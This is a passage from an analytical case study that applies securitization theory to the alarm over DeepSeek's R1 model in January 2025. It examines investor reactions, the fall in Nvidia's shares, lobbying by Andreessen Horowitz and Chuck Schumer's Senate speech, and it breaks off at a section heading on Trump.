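# The DeepSeek "Sputnik moment" of January 2025 and American AI policy: a case study in securitization

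## What securitization means, what DeepSeek released, and what policy was already under way

The DeepSeek "Sputnik moment" is the name that American investors, officials and heads of AI companies gave to the alarm of late January 2025, when a little-known Chinese company seemed to have caught up with leading American AI at a fraction of the price. On Monday 20 January, the day of Donald Trump's second inauguration, DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers, and let anyone download it. The same day, Trump revoked Joe Biden's main executive order on AI. On Tuesday he announced Stargate, a private plan to spend up to $500 billion on American data centers, and on Thursday he signed an AI order of his own. Attention to R1 grew over the week. By Monday 27 January, DeepSeek's chatbot was the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store, shares in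 American chip companies were falling steeply, and comparisons with the Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957 were widespread.

On 4 October 1957, the Soviet Union put the first artificial satellite into orbit. In *What Would a ‘Sputnik Moment’ for US–China AI Competition Look Like?*, a January 2025 commentary for the British defense think tank RUSI, Huw Roberts tells the usual story that Americans panicked over a gap in space technology, President Eisenhower argued in 1958 that a lasting gap would threaten American leadership and national security, and the founding of NASA followed. Congress also funded science and language teaching, and the Pentagon set up the research agency now called DARPA. It is less clear how frightened the public was. Eisenhower at first told reporters that the satellite did not worry him, and many ordinary Americans seem to have been more curious than afraid. The alarm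 was loudest in Congress and the press. The United States had also announced its own satellite program in 1955, so Sputnik did not cause everything that followed it. Later speakers have often used the comparison, including Barack Obama in 2011 about research spending, the investor Kai-Fu Lee about China's reaction to the victories of Google DeepMind's Go program, and General Mark Milley in 2021 about a Chinese hypersonic weapon test.

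Calling an event a Sputnik moment implies that a shock caused a national response. Much American AI policy came after R1, but it is harder to establish that R1 caused it. The answer depends on how claims of danger turn into policy, what DeepSeek had actually done, and what Washington was already doing.

### How an issue becomes a matter of security

Securitization is the process by which people come to accept an issue as a threat to survival that justifies measures outside ordinary politics. Baele and Thomson's *Securitization Theory* traces the idea to a 1989 working paper by the Danish scholar Ole Wæver, who argued against the assumptions that threats exist before anyone talks about them and that more security is always better. Wæver borrowed from the philosopher J. L. Austin, who had pointed out that some statements are actions rather than descriptions, such as saying "I do" at a wedding.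 In Wæver's view, a minister who calls something a matter of national security is likewise claiming a special right to deal with it, whether or not it proves to be a threat.

Wæver, Barry Buzan and Jaap de Wilde built a full theory on this in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). A securitizing actor, usually somebody with authority, declares that something's survival is threatened. The thing threatened, called the referent object, is often the state, but the examples in Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) include a whole economy, a single industry and a dominant ideology. The declaration is only a securitizing move, and it can fail. It becomes securitization when the audience that matters accepts the claim. The actor can then take exceptional measures, such as secrecy or special powers, that the audience would not normally tolerate.

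"Sputnik moment" fits this scheme awkwardly because the phrase usually refers to a threat to American technological leadership, and a country can survive losing its lead. To make a full securitizing move, a speaker must also claim that losing the lead would put the nation itself, or its way of life, at risk. Some speakers make that claim explicitly, while others leave listeners to infer it.

Most public issues stay inside ordinary politics, where people argue over them, weigh them against other priorities and vote. Securitization, according to the 1998 book that Critical Legal Thinking quotes, is "the move that takes politics beyond the established rules of the game". The book treats this as mostly a bad thing, because it leaves less room for anyone to object, and favors returning issues to normal bargaining. Some critics reply that a few problems, such as climate change, deserve emergency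 treatment.

Securitization theorists study how people come to believe in a threat and what that belief then allows, without judging whether the threat is real. Baele and Thomson list the rise of China among the issues whose actual danger the theorists set aside. Critical Legal Thinking compares terrorism with road accidents, which kill far more people each year but which governments do not treat as an emergency. One can therefore hold that American officials securitized DeepSeek whether or not DeepSeek was dangerous. Evidence about what R1 could do helps in judging whether the alarm was sensible, which is a separate question from whether it worked.

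Later scholars found the 1998 version too mechanical. Thierry Balzacq argued in 2005 that the success of securitization depends on the audience, the context and the speaker's power; Baele and Thomson quote his description of it as a "situated interactive activity". Context mattered a good deal in January 2025. A Chinese technical success arrived in the first week of a new administration, and the audience had been hearing for several years that AI was a contest with China. Securitizing claims that might have sounded odd in 2015 therefore needed hardly any defense.

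Roe (2008), in *Actor, audience(s) and emergency measures*, went further and split the audience in two. Roe's case was the British government's decision to join the invasion of Iraq in 2003. The public could give moral support by agreeing that Iraq was a security problem, but the more crucial formal support came from Parliament, which had to agree to the extraordinary means. Roe treats these as two stages, first identification and then mobilization. The distinction is a little awkward to apply to Washington. Where a measure needs a statute or an appropriation, Congress is the formal audience and its votes are on record. But a president can sign an executive order, and the Commerce Department can write an export rule under existing law, without a vote. In such cases the formal audience is a few officials, and the person who makes the claim may also approve the measure.

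Scholars also disagree about what counts as successful securitization. Floyd (2016), in *Extraordinary or Ordinary Emergency Measures*, points out that Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde give more than one answer. In one passage they require emergency action that breaks free of rules, in another they "do not push the demand so high", and elsewhere they leave the decision to the audience. Floyd instead proposes three conditions: an actor identifies a threat that justifies a response, that actor or someone acting on the actor's instructions changes behavior, and the actor justifies the change by pointing to the threat. The measure need not be extraordinary, the threat need not be existential, and no audience has to approve.

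Under this test, an investor or company head who raises the alarm is not a securitizing actor, since neither can order the government to do anything. Floyd calls such appeals securitizing requests. *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998) also counts lobbyists and pressure groups as securitizing actors. That broader usage is convenient, but Floyd's distinction is useful here because many of the most vocal people in January 2025 could only ask the government to act. Floyd also gives a workable definition of "exceptional" measures in a democracy. A measure is exceptional if it is a new law or emergency power that the government justifies by citing the threat, or if it applies existing security machinery to something new. A law against one foreign company's app could qualify, but a faster permit under an ordinary statute would not.

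Floyd's most useful point for the DeepSeek case is a criticism of Mark Salter, who had proposed treating new policies and powers as the evidence that securitization had succeeded. Floyd objects that an observer cannot be sure those policies really answer the threat and are not ones that the actors "would have launched regardless". Floyd's remedy is to look for the justification that the actors themselves give, which seems too weak here. An official who already wanted a measure has good reason to cite the week's alarm to justify it, and Floyd counts what actors do as securitization even if they are insincere. This approach is defensible for recording what practitioners take themselves to be doing. Finding out whether the alarm changed anything also requires a baseline, a record of the policy that the government had adopted or announced before it.

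### Threats, risks and humanity

*The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) distinguishes two grammars that speakers use to present AI as a security matter. Threat grammar names an enemy, stresses urgency and calls for exceptional action. Risk grammar describes conditions that could lead to harm, often with no culprit, and calls for precautions such as monitoring and safety margins. Ordinary politics uses neither grammar and treats AI as one more thing to govern, with benefits that are open to trade-offs.

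A strong open-weight model from China, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, fits either grammar. A speaker using the first could cite the model's benchmark scores to argue that China is overtaking America and that America must remove whatever slows it down. A speaker using the second could cite the same scores to warn that anyone in any country can strip the safeguards out of a model this capable, and to call for testing.

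Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells collected twenty-five texts from US government bodies, from scientists and technical organizations, and from the press, chiefly CNN and *The New York Times*, and coded them under thirty headings. "Security" came up 1,367 times and "risk" 1,135 times, compared with 383 for "threat" and 255 for "adversary". The emphasis differed sharply between institutions. In President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023, regulation made up 20.32% of all codings and militarization 1.60%. In the 2019 interim report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a body that advised the president and Congress, regulation made up 3.34% and militarization 10.67%, and the commission referred to China 696 times. Two of the twenty-five texts contained no security grammar.

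Their main explanation is institutional, with bodies that have a defense mandate speaking of threats and executive departments speaking of managing risks. They also consider whether the president makes the difference, since the threat texts mostly date from Trump's first term and the risk texts from Biden's. They rightly call this inconclusive, because the first-term documents in which they find the most threat language came from the commission and Congress's research service, while one of Trump's orders, from 2020, reads more like risk management. Twenty-five hand-picked texts are not enough to distinguish between the two explanations. Counting codes also doesn't show whether anybody believed the speakers, which is half of what securitization is about. The study does benefit from its timing, since the two researchers first submitted it on 29 November 2024, about seven weeks before R1, and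 so did not devise the categories with DeepSeek in mind.

Floyd objects to treating risk as a separate logic because the analyst then decides what counts as security, regardless of how the people practising it see it. An official who orders precautions may well think of them as security policy. The objection is weaker if the two grammars only describe how people talk.

Macrosecuritization means presenting something as a threat to all of humanity rather than to one nation. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells found it mainly among scientists and technical experts. Their example in threat grammar is the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement of 2023, which put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Scientists' statements from the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Oxford, Beijing and Venice are closer to risk grammar. Some technical writers focused instead on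 rivalry between nations. The former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner, for example, wrote in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* of a "free world" in danger from rivals such as China.

National and global securitization can work against each other. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells cite Nathan Sears, who concluded that earlier attempts to securitize threats to humanity failed mainly because great powers put their own security first. With AI, the fear is that a race would lead each side to take fewer precautions and make agreements harder to reach. They do not think this outcome is inevitable, though. If Washington made AI companies guard their models against Chinese theft, the same safeguards would help keep those models from terrorists. The United States gave up its biological weapons so that its adversaries would be less likely to acquire them, and this made the whole world safer. They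 argue that the choice of referent object matters less than how speakers frame the threat and which measures follow, and they prefer to manage risk within ordinary politics.

In *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China*, Zeng (2021) argues that Beijing has been securitizing AI too, to mobilize local governments, companies, intellectuals and the public. Zeng also argues that the resulting techno-nationalism could seriously harm China's own AI industry.

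### What DeepSeek released

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in Hangzhou in July 2023 as an offshoot of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund he had co-founded, which funded the research. The company released two important models within a month. The first, V3, came out in December 2024 and is a general language model of the kind behind most chatbots. It has 671 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, but uses only 37 billion of them for each word or piece of a word. This design, called mixture of experts, saves a great deal of computing. The company's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) rates V3's performance as level with that of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then among the leading American models.

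R1 is V3 with further training in reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company's researchers gave the V3 base model problems in mathematics, coding and logic whose answers a program could check. The model made sixteen attempts at each problem, and the program scored each attempt for correctness and format. The training then made attempts that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely, a form of reinforcement learning, or training by reward. The researchers gave the model no examples of reasoning to copy. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a hard American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its written working grew longer and included more checking. This first version, R1-Zero, was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. To make R1, the researchers added several thousand conversational examples, more reinforcement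 learning and training on general tasks such as writing. *LLMs4All* (2025), a survey of language models, rates R1's reasoning as on a par with that of o1, OpenAI's reasoning model.

DeepSeek published R1's parameters under a license that permits almost any use, but it did not release the training data. It had shown a preview of the model on 20 November 2024, two months before the alarm, which is somewhat relevant to the later argument over whether anybody should have been surprised.

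The number that traveled furthest was the training cost, about $5.6 million. It belongs to V3. DeepSeek's engineers counted the hours that their chips ran and multiplied by an assumed rent of $2 an hour, as the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* sets out:

| Stage of training | Chip hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Main training on text | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
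| Final tuning | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The $5.6 million figure is the rental price of the chips for one successful training run of V3. The engineers state that it excludes earlier research and trial experiments on the design, the algorithms and the data. It also excludes salaries and the cost of buying the chips. RUSI noted at the time that the overall cost, with hardware, labor and experiments, was significantly higher. The figure also omits the reinforcement learning that turned V3 into R1, so it is wrong to say that R1 cost $5.6 million.

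The number is about right for what it covers. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) independently estimates, from the size of the model and the amount of training text, that training took about 2.5 million chip hours, close to the 2.8 million that DeepSeek reported. Its dollar estimate of $2.9 million is lower than DeepSeek's because it assumes a lower price for computing. DeepSeek had not found a way around the scaling laws, the known regularities that link a model's size, its data and the computing it needs.

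Comparisons with American models are less reliable. *LLMs4All* compares V3's cost with $50 to $100 million for GPT-4, and RUSI compares it with $78 million for GPT-4o. The American figures are estimates. V3 was cheap, but some of the gap with GPT-4 exists because GPT-4 dates from March 2023, when reaching a given level of performance took much more computing.

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips. Nvidia had designed the H800 for China, with slower links between chips than its flagship H100, to comply with the American export limits of October 2022. Much of the engineering in V3 keeps chips working while data moves between them, as one would expect from a team with slow links. The United States brought the H800 under its controls in October 2023, and DeepSeek had obtained its chips by then, according to a RUSI commentary. V3 is therefore poor evidence about whether export controls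 work. The chips were legal to sell when DeepSeek got them, so the model does not show that restricted chips were getting through, and the stricter rules had perhaps not had time to have an effect. DeepSeek's founder had named access to chips as the company's biggest challenge, according to the same commentary.

Price probably explains much of the app's rise, which is a separate matter from the model's quality. DeepSeek let people use R1 on their phones for free, while OpenAI limited o1 to paying subscribers. Users could also watch R1's reasoning on screen, which OpenAI did not allow with o1. News coverage then led more people to try the app, and their downloads led to more coverage. It is hard to say how much each of these factors mattered. App charts rank recent downloads, so first place meant that a great many Americans had tried DeepSeek that week, but not that they had given up ChatGPT.

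RUSI judged the models impressive but the comparison with Sputnik mostly wrong. Western companies already knew many of DeepSeek's techniques, could learn the rest from the open models, and had more computing power to apply them. RUSI argued that a real Sputnik moment would require China to pass the United States, either by integrating AI more thoroughly into its economy or by finding a different route to advanced AI. This argument was about capabilities, and politicians could use the phrase without rebutting it.

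### Policy before the alarm

By 27 January 2025 the American government had already taken or announced the following steps.

- **7 October 2022:** The Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and of equipment for making them.
- **17 October 2023:** The department tightened the limits, which now covered the H800.
- **2 December 2024:** It added controls on the high-speed memory that AI chips need, and restricted trade with about 140 more companies and organizations.
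- **13 January 2025:** The outgoing Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips that sorted countries into three groups. It also controlled exports of the parameters of the most powerful closed models. Companies had until May to comply with most of it.
- **20 January 2025:** Trump revoked Biden's 2023 order on AI, under which developers of the largest models had to report their training and test results to the government.
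- **21 January 2025:** Trump announced Stargate at the White House with the heads of OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle.
- **23 January 2025:** Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". It directed officials to review what remained of Biden's AI policy and to write an action plan within 180 days.

The last three steps came on or after the day of R1's release, but it is very unlikely that they were responses to it. The Republican platform had promised in July 2024 to repeal Biden's order. Three large companies do not put together a $500 billion plan overnight, and Executive Order 14179 contains no reference to DeepSeek. The language of emergency also predated R1. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells note that in 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan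 Project to speed up the development of artificial general intelligence.

Chip controls, deregulation and a vast building program were therefore all in place or under way before most Americans had heard of DeepSeek. If a later measure continues one of these policies, a mention of R1 in a speech is not enough to show that the alarm caused it. The earlier policies did not include any step against DeepSeek itself or any federal rule overriding state AI laws (preemption).

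However, the baseline includes only measures that officials had made public, not those they were quietly preparing, so a measure absent from the list may still have had nothing to do with DeepSeek. Some measures on the list were also not certain to last. The outgoing administration issued the diffusion rule with a week left in office, and nobody could be sure that the next administration would keep it.

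With that caution, the same five questions apply to every claim and decision that followed:

1. Who spoke, and could that person act or only ask others to?
2. What did the speaker present as under threat?
3. Who had to agree, and did they?
4. What did the government then do?
5. Was that step already in the baseline?

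## Investors: the fall in Nvidia's shares and Andreessen's comparison

Marc Andreessen, who co-founded the browser company Netscape and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, made the best-known use of the phrase. On Sunday 26 January 2025 he posted on X that R1 was "AI's Sputnik moment". He did not say what was under threat or what anyone should do about it, so in Floyd's terms the post is at most the start of a securitizing request. His firm made the actual requests over the next ten days.

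On Monday, shares in Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI companies use, fell by about 17%. No company had ever lost so much market value in a day. Reports of the loss range from $589 billion to $600 billion, but the $600 billion in many headlines is a rounded figure. California Insider's *Nvidia Loses Nearly $600 Billion in Biggest Single-Day Market Loss in History* gives Friday's close as $142.62. A CNBC report, NBC DFW's *Nvidia sheds almost $600 billion in market cap*, gives Monday's close as $118.58, a fall of 16.86%, which matches the $589 billion in Investing.com's *Nvidia sheds $589 billion in market cap on DeepSeek concerns* (2025). California Insider gives a Monday close seven cents lower and a loss of $593.7 billion.

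According to Mok, in *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*, the shares rose about 9% on Tuesday, recovering a little under half of the loss. Siegler (2026), in *DeepSought*, recalls that they had largely recovered within a couple of weeks but stayed somewhat depressed until the summer, and that Nvidia later became the first company worth $5 trillion.

Andreessen's post came a day before Nvidia's shares fell, but there is no good reason to think the post caused the fall. DeepSeek had published its training-cost figure a month earlier and released R1 a week earlier. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, attributes the market's delayed reaction to the time it took for download figures and outside analyses to circulate.

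### What investors were afraid of

One explanation of the fall is that investors expected companies to need fewer chips. If a laboratory could train a leading model for a few million dollars, the building plans of American technology companies looked extravagant. Analysts at the investment bank Cantor wrote that day of "fears of peak spending on GPUs", the type of chip Nvidia sells. This fear did not require a foreign enemy, since a similar model from an American university could also have set it off.

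The other explanation is that China was overtaking America. Journalists often combined the two. In *Marc Andreessen warns Chinese ChatGPT rival DeepSeek is ‘AI’s Sputnik moment’*, Hetzner (2025) wrote that China might be about to overtake the United States, and a few paragraphs later that AI might not need tens of thousands of the latest chips. The entrepreneur Neal Khosla combined them differently in a 24 January post that Hetzner quotes, calling DeepSeek a Chinese state operation that was faking its low costs to make American AI unprofitable. His claim put a commercial fear in the language of a security threat, but he gave no evidence for it.

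The pattern of gains and losses favors the first explanation. Taboga lists the changes between Friday's close and Monday's:

| Share or index | Change |
|---|---|
| Nvidia | −17.0% |
| SOX index of chip companies | −9.1% |
| Alphabet (Google) | −4.2% |
| Microsoft | −2.1% |
| S&P 500 | −1.5% |
| Amazon | +0.2% |
| Meta | +1.9% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% |

Companies that sell chips or build data centers lost the most. Broadcom, another chip designer, also fell 17%, and Oracle, a Stargate partner, fell 14%. Meta's shares rose, even though it gave away a competing open model, Llama. If investors had mainly feared that Chinese models would beat American ones, Meta's shares should have fallen. Meta and Amazon buy enormous numbers of chips, so cheaper AI would save them money.

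The evidence isn't conclusive. Alphabet buys chips on the same scale, and its shares fell by 4.2%. OpenAI and Anthropic, R1's most direct competitors, had no listed shares. Taboga also warns that the window overlapped with an earnings season and that the figures are not estimates of DeepSeek's effect. Still, the chip explanation accounts for the differences between companies much better than the China explanation does.

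Bond prices offer a rougher check. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) examined 47 model releases from late 2022 to 2025 and found that long-term US Treasury yields typically fell by about a tenth of a percentage point around the release of closed models and rose by about as much around open ones. Among the 23 open releases, the change in yields did not differ meaningfully between Chinese and other developers. The sample is small, and bond investors may care about different things from Nvidia shareholders. But if Chinese origin in itself alarmed investors, one might have expected yields to move differently around the Chinese releases.

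Even a clearer result would be weak evidence that investors had accepted a security threat, because share prices reflect expected profits. Somebody who believed that losing the AI race would endanger the nation might well have bought Nvidia on 27 January, since the government would presumably respond to a second Sputnik by paying for a lot of computing. The same person might have sold, expecting tighter limits on Nvidia's sales to China. The belief therefore can't be inferred from the price. No measure needed shareholders' consent either, so in Roe's terms they could offer some moral support, as part of the public, but no formal support.

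Schwartz and Garfinkle (2025), in *After pouring billions into AI, venture capital faces a reckoning*, interviewed about ten investors and bankers the day after the fall, and most of them talked about money. Aaron Jacobson of the firm NEA called DeepSeek "a gut check relative to valuations". Others looked forward to cheaper models for the small companies they had backed. Joshua Kushner was the exception. He complained in a post on X that "pro America" technologists were supporting a Chinese model trained on the work of American ones. Kushner's firm, Thrive Capital, was a leading investor in OpenAI, which NEA had declined to back. These are only a few quotations, but the investor with the most to lose from R1 was the one who discussed it in national terms.

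An opinion writer in the Atlanta newspaper AJC used the fall in Nvidia's shares as a reason for ordinary people to worry about China, although the fall came mostly from doubts about chip sales. The writer noted that 62% of American adults own stocks and warned that their retirement accounts could suffer if the country lost its lead in AI.

### What Andreessen Horowitz asked for

On 31 January, Alex Rampell, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, published the firm's first long response, *Why DeepSeek Is a Gift to the American People* (Rampell, 2025). Rampell calls the Sputnik comparison "a bit imprecise" and thinks it probably understates the event, because the satellite only beeped, whereas AI could become the source of most of what people know. Whoever controls AI, Rampell argues, will control the answers to questions such as what happened on 4 June 1989, when the Tiananmen Square killings took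 place. This is closer to a full securitizing move than Andreessen's post, because Rampell presents an adversary as a threat to a society's grasp of the truth.

Rampell proposes a less dramatic remedy, which is for America to embrace open innovation and keep regulatory burdens low. Rampell also blames the Biden administration for trying to bar open models, but this overstates what Biden did, since the 2023 order did not forbid anyone from publishing a model's parameters. Rampell rejects the idea that DeepSeek was a Communist Party deception, arguing that China has abundant mathematical talent and that a breakthrough there should surprise nobody.

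Perault (2025), the firm's head of AI policy, made a more specific request on 4 February. *Setting the Agenda for Global AI Leadership* argues that Congress should make the rules for how companies design and build AI models, and that states should limit themselves to enforcing general laws on matters such as consumer protection and civil rights. Perault reasons that fifty sets of rules would slow American developers, especially small ones without legal departments, and that users would then turn to products from China or Russia. He points out that Texas and California did not set policy for the space race. He also raises the option of a moratorium on state regulation.

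Preemption was not in the baseline, and a federal preemption law justified by Chinese competition would also meet Floyd's definition of an exceptional measure. But the idea predates R1. Perault credits the moratorium to a December 2024 report by a bipartisan House task force, and Andreessen Horowitz had already fought a California AI safety bill that year. R1 is also poor evidence for his argument, because hardly any state rules on model development were in force in January 2025, so they can't explain how a Chinese company had caught up.

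Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) stood to gain from all of this. *Accelerating the American Scientific Enterprise Through Innovation and Openness* (2025), its submission to the government, says the firm holds stakes in many AI developers and is a leading investor in open-source ones. Free models cut its companies' costs, and a single set of national rules would cut their legal bills. The firm was also well placed to lobby for these policies. *How should states regulate AI?*, a POLITICO podcast with Perault, introduces it as having ties to the Trump administration. These interests do not make the firm's arguments wrong, but they make it unlikely that DeepSeek changed what the firm wanted, as opposed to how it argued for it.

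### The case against the comparison

Several commentators rejected the analogy within days. Sebastien Laye argued in The Hill's *No, DeepSeek isn't America's AI Sputnik moment* that DeepSeek had reproduced existing models more cheaply and that the United States, unlike in 1957, was not behind. Huw Roberts had made a similar point for RUSI. But America was not far behind in 1957 either. Siegler notes that it was already close to reaching space, and many believe it could have got there first. If Sputnik shocked a country that was nearly level with its rival, R1 resembles it more than Laye allows.

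A second RUSI commentary, Tobias Feakin's *DeepSeek’s Disruption*, replies that China doesn't need the best model to gain influence. Cheap models could make it the preferred supplier in Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia, and let it shape technical standards there. This is plausible, though in early 2025 it was a prediction about adoption and not something R1 had shown.

Yasir Atalan's objection seems harder to answer. In *DeepSeek’s Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, he points out that DeepSeek trained its models on American-designed chips and drew on American research, whereas Sputnik owed little to American technology. He also argues that AI advances by small steps that rivals can copy, so no single launch decides the race. Feakin's best response is that dependence on American chips gives Washington less leverage when each model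 needs fewer of them. But Atalan had anticipated this point. Serving a model to millions of people still takes a lot of computing, and export controls could hold China back at that stage.

In *DeepSeek and the Not-So-Sputnik Moment*, the columnist Kenan Malik (2025) argues that R1 was no technical advance, that its real effect was on the economics of AI, and that the analogy mostly reveals American "neuroses". He adds that if a US university had made the same model, people would have praised it without any global tumult. A defender of the analogy can accept that last claim, since Americans would not have panicked over a British satellite either, and it is reasonable to worry more about a rival's abilities than a friend's. Malik is probably right about the political alarm, but his claim fits the stock market less well, because a cheap American model would have raised the same doubts about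 Nvidia's sales.

Malik is the only one of these critics who rejects both the comparison and the kind of response it implies. Laye goes on to ask for an "Apollo Program for AI" and closes by urging Americans to embrace "this new Sputnik moment". Atalan wants more AI infrastructure, support for open models and reformed export controls, and warns that the next Chinese breakthrough could be a real Sputnik moment. Readers could conclude from either piece that the analogy was bad history but that the government should act on it anyway.

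### Would cheaper models mean fewer chips?

The standard reply to frightened shareholders was the Jevons paradox, named after the Victorian economist William Stanley Jevons, who observed that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal. Rampell, Atalan, Laye and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, cited it. Cantor made much the same argument when it told clients to buy Nvidia.

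Whether efficiency raises or lowers total use depends on how strongly demand responds to price. Suppose that a unit of AI work needs *c* chips, that its price is proportional to *c*, and that each 1% cut in price raises use by about *e*%. Total demand for chips is then proportional to *c* raised to the power (1 − *e*), so the paradox occurs only if *e* is above 1. Halving the chips needed per unit cuts total chip use by 29% if *e* is 0.5 and doubles it if *e* is 2.

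In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) used daily price changes on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to many models, to estimate the price elasticity of demand at just above 1. At 1.1, halving the chips needed per unit would raise total chip use by only 7%. Some of the response must come from customers switching between sellers of the same model, which doesn't add to total demand, so Demirer and colleagues doubt that the Jevons paradox holds across the market in the short run.

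Rampell's version is about the long run, when people find new uses for cheap AI, so daily prices can't test it. Demirer and colleagues also report that the average price paid per token, the unit of text by which sellers bill, stayed roughly constant while the price of any given level of ability collapsed. Customers seem to have spent much of the saving on better models.

Later events look more like Rampell's prediction. Taboga estimates that weekly use on OpenRouter rose from 0.53 trillion tokens in January 2025 to 58 trillion in July 2026. Nvidia's quarterly revenue grew from $44 billion to $82 billion in the year to April 2026. Taboga calls this the Jevons paradox in practice, but models also became far more capable over those months, and demand might have risen sharply without any fall in cost. In September 2026, however, the chief economist of Ramp, a company that tracks business spending,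 told Fortune (2026) of a "crack in the AI thesis", as buyers began to treat tokens as an interchangeable commodity instead of rushing to the best models.

Capital spending by the largest buyers tests the original fear most directly. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, adds up the figures for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, from which one can work out approximate totals for earlier periods:

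| Period | Combined capital spending |
|---|---|
| 2024, average quarter | about $62 billion |
| Third quarter of 2025 | about $114 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026 | over $210 billion |

The four companies expect to spend a total of $720 to $740 billion in 2026, nearly three times the 2024 total. Investors who sold Nvidia because they expected these companies to stop buying chips soon were wrong. The companies are betting on future demand, however, and their combined free cash flow, the money left after such spending, fell by 70% in a year.

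The increase in AI spending had also begun before the alarm. Microsoft said on 3 January 2025 that it would spend about $80 billion on AI data centers in its financial year, and Meta announced a budget of $60 to $65 billion on 24 January, the last trading day before Nvidia's shares fell. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was already saying that the money would extend American technological leadership. Five days later he told analysts that the world's standard open model ought to be American. He mentioned DeepSeek, but did not give it as the reason for the budget.

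By October 2026, the explanations for the spending that Fitzgerald quotes do not mention China. Amazon's executives cite customer demand and a "once in a lifetime opportunity", Google's cite investment in AI, and Meta's cite the amount of computing its Muse model needs. Miller (2026), in *Alphabet, Microsoft earnings reveal surging AI demand as spending soars*, also links the spending to demand. Executives on earnings calls are addressing shareholders, who want to hear about returns, and the same companies may well give officials a different reason. But shareholders are the ones who have to accept the cost, and the companies have apparently not needed a Chinese threat to persuade them.

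## Elected officials: Schumer's speech and Trump's wake-up call

Unlike shareholders, members of Congress and the president could act on the alarm, so their reactions to DeepSeek mattered more. The two best-known official statements came from Chuck Schumer, the Democratic minority leader, in the Senate on 27 and 28 January 2025, and from President Trump, at his golf resort in Doral, near Miami, late on the afternoon of 27 January. Both used the phrase "wake-up call", but Schumer said Congress needed one and Trump said American industry did.

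### Schumer on the Senate floor

Schumer's remarks on the Monday, printed in the Congressional Record as *Artificial Intelligence*, were only a few sentences long. He reported that "today's announcement from China" was being called AI's Sputnik moment, and warned that America would fall behind if Congress did not lead the way. R1 had come out a week earlier and Monday's news was the fall in share prices, so Schumer seems to have dated the event from the day Washington noticed it. He also attributed the release to China, although a private company had made it.

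He gave a longer speech the next day, covering four subjects (Congressional Record, 2025). DeepSeek came second, after the Trump administration's overnight freeze on federal grants and before Robert F. Kennedy Jr.'s nomination as health secretary and the pardons for the rioters of 6 January 2021.

Schumer began the DeepSeek passage with Sputnik, which had "ignited a space race" that America won, and said the country had faced "a similar inflection point" the day before. Recalling that victory implies that a national effort would succeed again. He attributed the comparison to others, saying only that the news "is being called" AI's Sputnik moment. His office used the phrase without attribution when it published its own text, Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Need To Expand Bipartisan Efforts*, whose full title ends with "AI's Sputnik Moment for America".

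Schumer then said that DeepSeek's chatbot ran more efficiently than American ones, had cost much less to develop, and had reached the top of Apple's chart "within hours" of the announcement. The climb actually took about a week. He concluded that China was catching up, which was a fair reading of R1 and more modest than claiming that China had taken the lead.

In his next sentence, he turned a technical race into a question of national security: "If America falls behind China on AI, we will fall behind everywhere". He listed the economy, the military, science and education. This claim goes beyond the phrase "Sputnik moment", but Schumer offered no argument for it. The obvious argument is that AI speeds up work in most other fields. If so, how widely a country uses AI may matter more than who trains the best model, and R1's benchmark scores are weak evidence of how widely AI is used.

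Schumer then escalated further, saying that DeepSeek's progress was "nothing compared to what will happen" if China won the race to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. "We cannot, we must not allow that to happen," he said. This was the closest he came to describing a threat to survival, but he never said what would happen or explained what a cheaper chatbot implied about how far away general intelligence was.

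Finally, Schumer asked Republicans to help "pass legislation and make the investments necessary for the United States to win", but he did not name a bill or an amount. The speech has a rival, a danger, a sense of urgency and an audience, but it lacks an exceptional measure, because asking Congress to legislate and spend is ordinary politics.

Like Andreessen Horowitz, Schumer already wanted what he was asking for, and R1 gave him a new reason to ask. He called DeepSeek "precisely why" he had made AI a priority in the previous Congress. He had led a working group of two Democrats and two Republicans, which in its May 2024 roadmap urged at least $32 billion a year in federal spending on AI outside defense. Floyd would call his speech a securitizing request, because he lacked the power to deliver what he wanted while the Republican majority decided what the Senate voted on.

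In his speech that day, Schumer treated China's progress in AI as a serious matter, but he treated the freeze on federal grants as the emergency. The DeepSeek passage does not contain the words "threat", "danger" or "security". In the passage on grants, he used the phrase "in danger" seven times, called the freeze "lawless, destructive, cruel" and demanded that Trump rescind it at once.

### Trump at Doral

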